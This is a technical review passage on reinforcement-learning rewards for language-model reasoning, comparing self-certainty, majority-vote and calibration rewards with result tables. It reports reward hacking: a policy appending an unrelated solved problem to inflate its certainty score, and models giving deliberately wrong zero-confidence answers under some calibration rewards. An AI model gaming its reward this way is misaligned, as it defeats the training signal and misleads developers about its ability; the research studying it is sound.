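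Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, saw both effects when they tested alternatives to Intuitor. With the sum of logs as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B's answers quickly became very short and its accuracy collapsed. With the mean, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer and longer answers until training became unstable. Self-certainty is also an average, but in their runs it was much harder to exploit.

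EM-RL's rewards are sums (He and colleagues list them as averages), so they too should favor short answers. Agarwal and colleagues still got good results with them, possibly because they used a validation set to decide when to stop training. Such a set normally requires some labelled questions.

### Comparisons with true labels

Zhao and colleagues trained with GRPO on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, first with true labels and then with self-certainty as the only reward. Agarwal and colleagues used 35,000 mathematics problems and 25,000 coding problems, with four samples per problem. For their work, the table shows the token version of EM-RL and true-label results from RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. Scores are percentages.

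| Study | Model | Test | Before training | Certainty reward | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | MATH500 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics tests | 24.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
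| Agarwal and colleagues | Eurus-2-7B-SFT | Two coding tests | 22.3 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Five mathematics tests | 19.6 | 19.9 | 25.6 |

Certainty rewards did about as well as true labels on the Qwen models with 7 billion parameters or more. But Llama-3.1-8B gained 6 points from labels and almost nothing from EM-RL. The choice of reward also mattered, because random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

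Zhao and colleagues also report that Intuitor transfers better to new subjects. After training on mathematics with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B solved 15.3% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, compared with 8.5% after training with true labels. The advantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters (19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with true labels) and was negligible at 14 billion (30.0% and 29.6%). The 3B model's score also fell to 8.1% without the KL penalty, a term that keeps the trained model close to the original.

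Most of Intuitor's gain came very early. After 10 updates, covering 1,280 problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.8% on MATH500, slightly more than at the end of training. This suggests that self-certainty is most useful as a warm-up. One pass through the data with Intuitor followed by one with true labels gave 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with true labels.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports large gains from about ten updates on a single unlabelled example. To make sure the model hadn't already seen the test questions, the team pre-trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that excluded them. A single example can't teach a model much mathematics, so the gains probably come from abilities it already had.

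### Rewarding whole answers or final answers

*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) derives RLSC from majority voting. Two independent samples match with probability Σ p(y)², summed over all possible answers y, so increasing that sum makes the policy more consistent. But y is the entire text, so two correct solutions with different wording count as a disagreement, while TTRL would compare only their final answers.

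After 10 or 20 RLSC updates on questions from AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% (4 of 30 problems) to 26.7% (8 of 30) on AIME itself. Li and colleagues did not compare RLSC with training on true labels.

It is unclear how much confidence contributed to these gains. RLSC multiplies the log probability of each sampled answer by p(y) + α, where p(y) is the answer's raw probability and α is a small constant. Li and colleagues found that α = 0.1 improved training. A 400-token solution in which every token has probability 0.97 has a raw probability of about 0.000005, so this α is about 20,000 times as large. Unless the policy is nearly certain of every token, all its solutions get almost the same weight, regardless of its confidence in them.

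van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, score only the final answer. Their method, RLSF, starts a candidate solution from each of the ten most probable first tokens and ranks the ten by the top-two gap in the final answer. A reward model learns this ranking and supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues' results suggest a weakness, since they found that token probabilities in the final answer were nearly always close to 1. Varying the first token may help by producing more varied reasoning.

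RLSF raised the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model on common-sense questions from 54.5% to 61.1% and cut its expected calibration error from 0.25 to 0.20. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.6% to 88.1%, but its calibration did not improve. Without any training, choosing the most confident of the ten candidate answers gave 89.2%. RLSF's main benefit on GSM8K was that the trained model needed to generate only one answer per question.

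RENT also found that accuracy was most closely related to entropy in the answer's final tokens and had little relation to entropy in the early tokens.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the policy writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains on 32 of the solutions. The policy votes again each time it returns to a question, so the labels can improve during training. This table shows accuracy before and after:

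| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, TTRL performed almost as well as training on the true test answers. On AMC, the average accuracy of a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points higher than that of the original model's majority votes. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on others, so the model wasn't just memorizing popular answers.

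Some of these gains probably come from correcting faulty behavior rather than improving mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. The gap should be much larger if only mathematical ability limited the model. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. TTRL cut that average to 624 and raised accuracy on those problems to 71.2%. Li and colleagues also note that the original Qwen models often fail to work properly in direct tests, so the size of a gain depends partly on how poorly the starting model works.

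Majority voting requires short answers that a program can compare. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* extends it to free text by grouping answers with the same meaning and rewarding those in larger groups. Its method, EMPO, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, from 32.1% to 50.1%.

### When the majority is wrong

All six methods assume that the most confident or most common answer is usually right. If a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, majority voting will reward the wrong answer, which is another case of confirmation bias. Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend RLSF for refining reasoning rather than for adding knowledge.

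Zuo and colleagues argue that training can work even when many labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first majority labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The difference comes from what they call a "lucky hit", where a wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 because it doesn't match the label, even though the label is also wrong.

But the accuracy of the rewards can be misleading. Suppose one of ten answers is right, two share the same mistake, and the other seven are wrong in different ways. Majority voting rewards the two that match, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. Yet GRPO gives each of the two matching wrong answers an advantage of +2 and the right answer −0.5, whereas true labels would give the right answer +3. Giving every answer a reward of 0 is also highly accurate when most answers are wrong. At the model's original AIME accuracy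 of 12.9%, those rewards would be correct about 87% of the time, but the model would learn nothing from them.

The published failures fit this explanation. TTRL added 45 points on the easiest problems in MATH-500 but only 17 on the hardest. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no benefit when a model had to predict an individual's values from statements about that person, a task where its confidence was a poor guide. Zhao and colleagues could not raise the near-zero score of the base Llama-3.2-3B model, probably because it didn't understand the chat format. They also found that incomplete questions could disrupt training.

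A policy may also learn to raise its score without improving its answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to measure self-certainty, the policy learned after about 100 updates to add an unrelated, already solved problem to its answers, and accuracy collapsed. Measuring self-certainty with the current policy prevented this in their runs, but He and colleagues found that training on certainty rewards eventually fails in other ways.

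### Versions designed for stability

Several later methods try to prevent wrong majorities from taking over. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which monitors each question and intervenes when the right answer seems to be losing its majority. It tracks the share of samples that match the leading answer (the match rate) and how often the leading answer changes (the flip rate). For example, if 40 of 64 samples match the leading answer, the match rate is 0.625, and if that answer changed in 3 of the last 10 steps, the flip rate is 0.3. A sudden change can be a useful warning, but a question the policy has always answered confidently and wrongly will look the same as one it has mastered.

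Other versions keep information that a simple vote discards. If 64 answers split 26, 25 and 13, TTRL gives both the runner-up and the least popular answer a reward of zero. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also aims for a more detailed reward and measures the model's confidence at each token from its few most probable options. *SelectTTRL* (2026) leaves TTRL's reward unchanged and trains on a selected subset of the questions, which saves computation but doesn't correct wrong votes.

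Only outside information can reveal an error that most of the samples share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check the policy's answers, so a popular false answer can lose the vote. This makes the reward more trustworthy wherever a suitable tool exists, but the policy no longer learns from its own certainty alone.

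## The case for checking confidence against outcomes

A certainty reward makes a model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Other researchers argue that confidence is useful only if training keeps comparing it with correctness. Their methods need the same right-or-wrong label for each answer as RLVR, but they also reward the model for accurately stating how likely it is to be right.

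### What ordinary training does to confidence

RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error the same reward as "I don't know". It therefore neither penalizes the policy for guessing nor rewards it for indicating when an answer is a guess.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Mean confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also measured overconfidence error, which is calculated like ECE but only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Across five mathematics benchmarks it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 over the same training, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. (Under the formula in the paper, overconfidence error could never exceed ECE, so the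 team probably averaged over the answers in the overconfident bins alone.)

Both confidence measures also became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.796 to 0.749, and that of stated confidence from 0.609 to 0.532, which is close to guessing. A developer who looked only at ECE would miss this decline and conclude that GRPO had improved the model's confidence.

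To explain the rise in confidence, Ma and colleagues show that a policy can maximize expected accuracy by putting all its probability on one correct solution. Their claim that every optimal policy does this is too strong, because a policy that splits its probability among a hundred correct solutions scores just as well. However, the reward does nothing to preserve that variety.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team trained Qwen3 models on either 500 common-sense questions or 500 content-moderation examples. The models gave the label directly with SFT and reasoned first with GRPO. Confidence is the probability of the token that states the label. The table shows accuracy and ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on OpenBookQA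 or XSTest.

| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with an added calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| XSTest | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

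Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) lowered expected calibration error (ECE) here, mainly by raising accuracy, but left nearly all confidences close to 1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did better because its loss on a one-token label is a proper scoring rule.

The models' reasoning explains why GRPO could not do the same. Before training, the team sampled 64 responses to each question, and between 94.6% and 99.9% of the label tokens had a probability above 0.99. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence. When the team replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite label, the model switched to that label in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The label token repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability has little to do with whether the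 conclusion is correct.

The added loss in the last column applies only to the label token. Its target is a probability of 1 if the answer is right and an even split among the options if it is wrong. The even split keeps the label consistent with the reasoning. With two options and a true accuracy of 0.7, the average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so even perfect training would leave some overconfidence.

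Preference tuning can also weaken the link between confidence and correctness, because DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of two answers compare with those under the reference model. However, *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) reports a small effect. When training and test data came from the same source, DPO after SFT left Qwen3-4B's average ECE on five datasets at 0.25. When the model was trained on one dataset and tested on five others, DPO raised average ECE from 0.258 to 0.279, although accuracy improved.

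CATTO adds a calibration term to DPO for each token. Let c be the probability of the model's top token, and let

a = σ(probability of the reference token − probability of its strongest rival).

The added loss is a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c. It encourages confidence where the reference token is ahead and discourages it where another token is ahead. For a fixed a, the loss is linear in c, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. It still cut average ECE to 0.212 on the same datasets and 0.222 on new ones, with little change in average accuracy. SFT with label smoothing, a simpler method that trains the model toward slightly less than full certainty, was sometimes better. On the ANLI dataset it reached 0.158, compared with 0.225 for CATTO.

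### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write an answer followed by a confidence c between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), pays

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one costs c². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier, so

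expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to Marie Curie having won her second Nobel Prize in 1911 and 0.2 to 1921. If those probabilities are accurate, answering 1911 with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, and answering 1921 with a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.04. Answering 1911 with a confidence of 1 would earn only 0.40.

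The reward is also equivalent to a set of answer-or-pass tests, a connection that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) develop in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. In each test a right answer scores 1, a pass scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t / (1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 2/3 the penalty is −2, as in the test that Ghosh and colleagues used. Stating a confidence of c amounts to answering every test with a threshold below c and passing on the rest. Averaging the scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t), gives the RLCR reward exactly:

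- right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

A model trained on a single threshold learns only whether its chance of success is above that value. RLCR covers all of them.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, so some questions were much harder than others. The model also had to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The table includes a baseline in which a second 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

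| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR and classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate because it gave almost every answer a confidence near 1. The RLCR model's ECE of 0.03 is much better, but it makes the model's confidence scores look somewhat more informative than they are. The model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 0.621, its average accuracy. Its confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

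The separate classifier did better on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and RLVR were almost equally accurate (72.7% and 72.9%), and RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10. But the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. A developer who wants to rank answers on familiar problems may therefore prefer the classifier, even though it requires running a second model.

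Most of RLCR's calibration benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Weighting the reward by confidence

A simpler reward would pay +s for a right answer and −s for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence. It seems reasonable because confident successes earn the most and confident errors cost the most. But the expected reward is

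ps − (1 − p)s = s(2p − 1).

This is a straight line in s. At p = 0.7 it is 0.4s, so the best report is 1. At p = 0.4 it is −0.2s, so the best report is 0. The policy would learn to state only whether its chance of being right is above one half. The ConfClip method uses a similar weighting, but it bases the weight on the model's own probability instead of a freely chosen number, and clips the weight. Clipping limits the weight's size but doesn't make the formula a proper scoring rule.

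Subtracting the probability has a very different effect. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses among fixed options. When it picks option k, to which it gave probability p_k, the reward is d_k − p_k, where d_k is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A right answer that had a probability of 0.7 earns 0.3, and a wrong one that had a probability of 0.3 loses 0.3. Because the model picks each option with probability p_k, the average update is

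Σ (d_k − p_k) ∇p_k = −∇ ½ Σ (p_k − d_k)².

On average over the model's choices, training with this reward is equivalent to training on half the Brier score. If option A is right in 70% of similar cases, the updates balance when the model gives it a probability of 0.7. In each of three runs, the reward gave a lower ECE than supervised training (0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079), and accuracy differed by at most a point. The reward needs an explicit probability for each option, which a model writing long solutions doesn't provide.

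### Logarithmic rewards

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, compare stating a confidence to placing a bet. Their reward is log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its expected value, p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c), has the slope

p / c − (1 − p) / (1 − c),

which is zero at c = p and changes from positive to negative there. The best report is again the true probability, but the penalties for extreme errors are much larger than with the Brier score. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 costs 4.6, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score, and one at a confidence of 1 would cost an infinite amount. The team therefore keeps c slightly away from 0 and 1.

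This reward doesn't measure accuracy, so the team protects the answers by excluding them from training. The model first writes an answer, which then counts as part of the question. The team trains only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model can't raise its reward by changing the answer, although updates to the shared network could affect later answers.

### When wrong answers pay

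Without that protection, a calibration reward can train a model to answer wrongly. The easiest way to be well calibrated is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues trained an RLVR model on the Brier score alone and applied the updates to the entire response. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0% with perfect calibration. When they restricted the updates to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53.

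Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if the calibration term isn't too large. This table shows the expected reward for a policy that always reports its true chance of being right:

| Reward | Formula | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Brier score only | −p(1 − p) | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| RLCR | p² | 0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1 |
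| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 2p² − p | 0 | −0.12 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Correctness and log score | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 0 | −0.31 | 0.09 | 1 |

If the reward is correctness minus twice the Brier score, a policy with a 30% chance of being right does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. That gets a reward of 0, while its best attempt with calibrated confidence gets −0.12 on average. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the log score in place of twice the Brier score, the cutoff is about 65%.

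Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest policy that is right with probability p reports c = p and earns pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p) on average. Under a proper scoring rule, a small change in the report has no first-order effect on the expected reward at c = p, so the slope with respect to p is f(p) − g(p). Being right more often therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as f is at least as large as g. Since f should rise with confidence and g should fall, it is enough to check this condition near c = 0.

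RLCR just passes, because f and g are both 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term makes f(0) equal to −1. With the log score, f goes to minus infinity as confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness is enough. Damani and colleagues prove the same point for bounded and unbounded scoring rules. Developers can still use the log score if they limit confidence to a narrower range and reduce the weight. For example, Tan and colleagues find that a weight of 1 / ln 202 is safe for confidences above 1/203.

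They tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows accuracy after training:

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
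| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since hard questions are more often below the cutoff. But the same reward did almost no harm on hard Big-Math problems, which the model solved only a third of the time. The theory shows which behavior earns more reward, but it doesn't show whether training will lead to that behavior. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the log score. In an artificial task where the model had to guess the next of five random outcomes, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, but on HotpotQA the same reward still produced 59.5% accuracy.

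Some of these failures may be desirable. The model in Tan and colleagues' tests sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and many HotpotQA questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. A user might prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 10% chance of being right. But the reward can't distinguish an honest refusal from a deliberate error, and the losses also affected questions the model could have answered.

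### The gradient conflict and DCPO

A reward can have the right optimum and still slow learning. Ma and colleagues prove that, in an overconfident model, the update that improves accuracy partly opposes the update that reduces confidence. Their proof assumes that more confident responses are more often right.

Suppose half of a policy's solutions are right, and its confidence is 0.95 in the right ones and 0.85 in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is then 0.90, which is 0.40 higher than its accuracy. If training can't change the confidence in each solution, it can lower the average only by making wrong solutions more common, because they have the lower confidence.

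But the proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. If training raises accuracy from 50% to 60% in this example, average confidence rises only to 0.91, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31 and calibration improves along with accuracy. The conflict also depends on each solution having a fixed confidence, but a model that writes its confidence as a number can lower that number without changing the solution.

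Their method, *decoupled calibration policy optimization* (DCPO), makes use of this. The model writes its solution, then a marker, then its confidence. The solution's tokens receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens receive a separate one based on

−|c − target|, with target = λ × (group accuracy) + (1 − λ) × z.

Group accuracy is the share of sampled answers to the same question that are right. It is a steadier signal than a single answer's outcome, z, because one answer might be right by luck. Including z as well lets the model learn different confidences for right and wrong answers to the same question.

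This table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy, and its ECE was slightly lower than RLCR's. Using one combined advantage for all tokens reduced accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. Dropping the individual outcomes from the target had little effect on accuracy but raised ECE to 0.209, so the steadier signal alone isn't enough for good calibration.

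Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's reward isn't a proper scoring rule. For a question with a group accuracy of 0.7 and λ = 0.5, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones should report 0.7, which gives an average absolute error of 0.21, but reporting 0.85 reduces that error to 0.15. Reporting the more common target minimizes absolute error, so DCPO can encourage overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right. Squared error would avoid this because it is lowest at the average target, 0.7.

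The claim that RLCR lowers accuracy is also in doubt. RLCR trailed DCPO by 4.3 points in Ma and colleagues' tests. But Damani and colleagues found a difference of less than a point between RLCR and RLVR on HotpotQA and mathematics, and Tan and colleagues found differences of at most about 2 points on most of their datasets. The conflict may matter in some training runs, but it doesn't seem to be a general problem.

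### Confidence values that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence of 0.3 only if the model sometimes writes 0.3. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the confidences stated by three open models were below 0.5, and they argue that this shortage of low values limits every method that uses reinforcement learning to train stated confidence.

The update for each possible confidence value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. Consider a question with a true success rate of 0.3 and a model that states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.3. The expected Brier scores are 0.6325 and 0.21, a difference of 0.4225. If the model states 0.3 with probability π, the update toward that value is π(1 − π) × 0.4225. This is 0.106 when π is 0.5 but only 0.004 when π is 0.01. At that lower probability, a group of 8 responses has only an 8% chance of containing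 0.3.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values per question. It appeared to be lowering its typical confidence without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the difficult MinervaMath benchmark than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

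Their solution, *CalibSFT*, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and every response gets a new confidence:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that are right) + ½ × z.

If 35 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a confidence target of 0.85 and the wrong ones 0.35, as in the DCPO example. The average target is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7, so the best single confidence to report under a proper scoring rule is still the true success rate. Because many questions are always or never solved, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The team therefore samples the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns its confidence from all the selected responses but its reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

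The table shows results with and without CalibSFT on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks in other subjects. All training used mathematics problems.

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
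| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.739 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved both calibration and ranking for every method, including two others that the team tested. The table also weakens the claim that RLCR doesn't improve ranking. RLCR's final AUROC on mathematics was 0.824, compared with 0.719 before training, even though the training curve was flat. RLCR also did slightly better than DCPO on accuracy and AUROC, which is further evidence that a combined reward need not harm accuracy.

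After fine-tuning with CalibSFT and without reinforcement learning, the model's ECE on mathematics was 0.142, but its AUROC in other subjects fell to 0.612, lower than before training. The model had learned to state a wider range of confidences without learning when its confidence on unfamiliar questions should be low.

The confidence scale also matters. With RLCR, CalibSFT cut ECE on mathematics by 0.055 when the model could state any probability to two decimal places, but by only 0.018 when it had to choose between "low", "medium" and "high". A coarse scale can't express the difference between a 75% and a 95% chance of being right.

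### Consistency across answers

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give inconsistent confidences. Suppose it is asked for the year of an event and answers 1911 with a confidence of 0.7 in one response and 1921 with a confidence of 0.6 in another. Only one year can be right, so the two confidences should add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is too high. Damani and colleagues test for this by sampling several responses to a question, grouping those that give the same answer, averaging the confidence in each group and checking whether the averages add up to more than 1.

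RLCR's sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often above 1, though still much closer to 1 than the RLVR model's sums. This test needs no answer key, so a developer can run it on new questions. It can reveal overconfidence but not which answer is right, and it misses errors that all the samples share.

Checking confidence against outcomes can also improve voting. Damani and colleagues weighted each of the RLCR model's votes by the model's stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote or weighting by token probability. With confidence weighting, a correct answer with fewer votes can win if the model is less confident in a more common wrong answer.

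### Transfer to new subjects

Calibration learned in one subject only partly carries over to others. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on that dataset and 0.21 on six others. After training on mathematics, it was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ECE was 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 in other subjects.

These figures are still much better than RLVR's ECE of 0.46 to 0.52 in new subjects in the same three comparisons. RLCR also had a lower ECE than RLVR in new subjects when training started from OLMo-2-7B (0.20 versus 0.48) or Qwen3-8B (0.17 versus 0.29). Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers better than a separate classifier because one network produces both the answer and the confidence, and because the confidence has to keep adjusting as the policy improves. They did not test these explanations separately.

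Accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to calibration. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of their model on 500 written analyses before training it with RLCR on mathematics. It was the best calibrated of all their mathematics models, but its accuracy in other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Instructing it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Without that instruction, confidence in the reasoning would have been a poor guide to whether the submitted answer was right.

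An ECE of around 0.2 is too large for decisions that depend on a known error rate, such as budgeting for corrections. A developer making such decisions would still need to check some answers from the new subject and adjust the scores, for example with isotonic regression.

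## The case for dividing a reward among tokens

Calibration rewards make a model's confidence in a whole answer more accurate, but GRPO still gives every token of the solution the same credit. It therefore reinforces filler in a successful answer as much as the decisive step.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's design gives every token in a response the same advantage. The only reward comes at the end, so the reward still to come is the same at every position. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which doesn't depend on position either.

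Giving every token in an answer the same credit works on average. The word "therefore" appears in right and wrong answers alike, so over many samples the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. A false date appears mainly in wrong answers, so it gradually becomes less probable. Until enough samples accumulate, though, much of each update is noise.

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the credit has the wrong sign. Another model split a GRPO-trained model's answers to 500 mathematics problems into steps and judged each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and GRPO would penalize them. In right answers, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO would reward them. Some of the penalties may be appropriate, since a step can be correct in itself but build on an earlier mistake.

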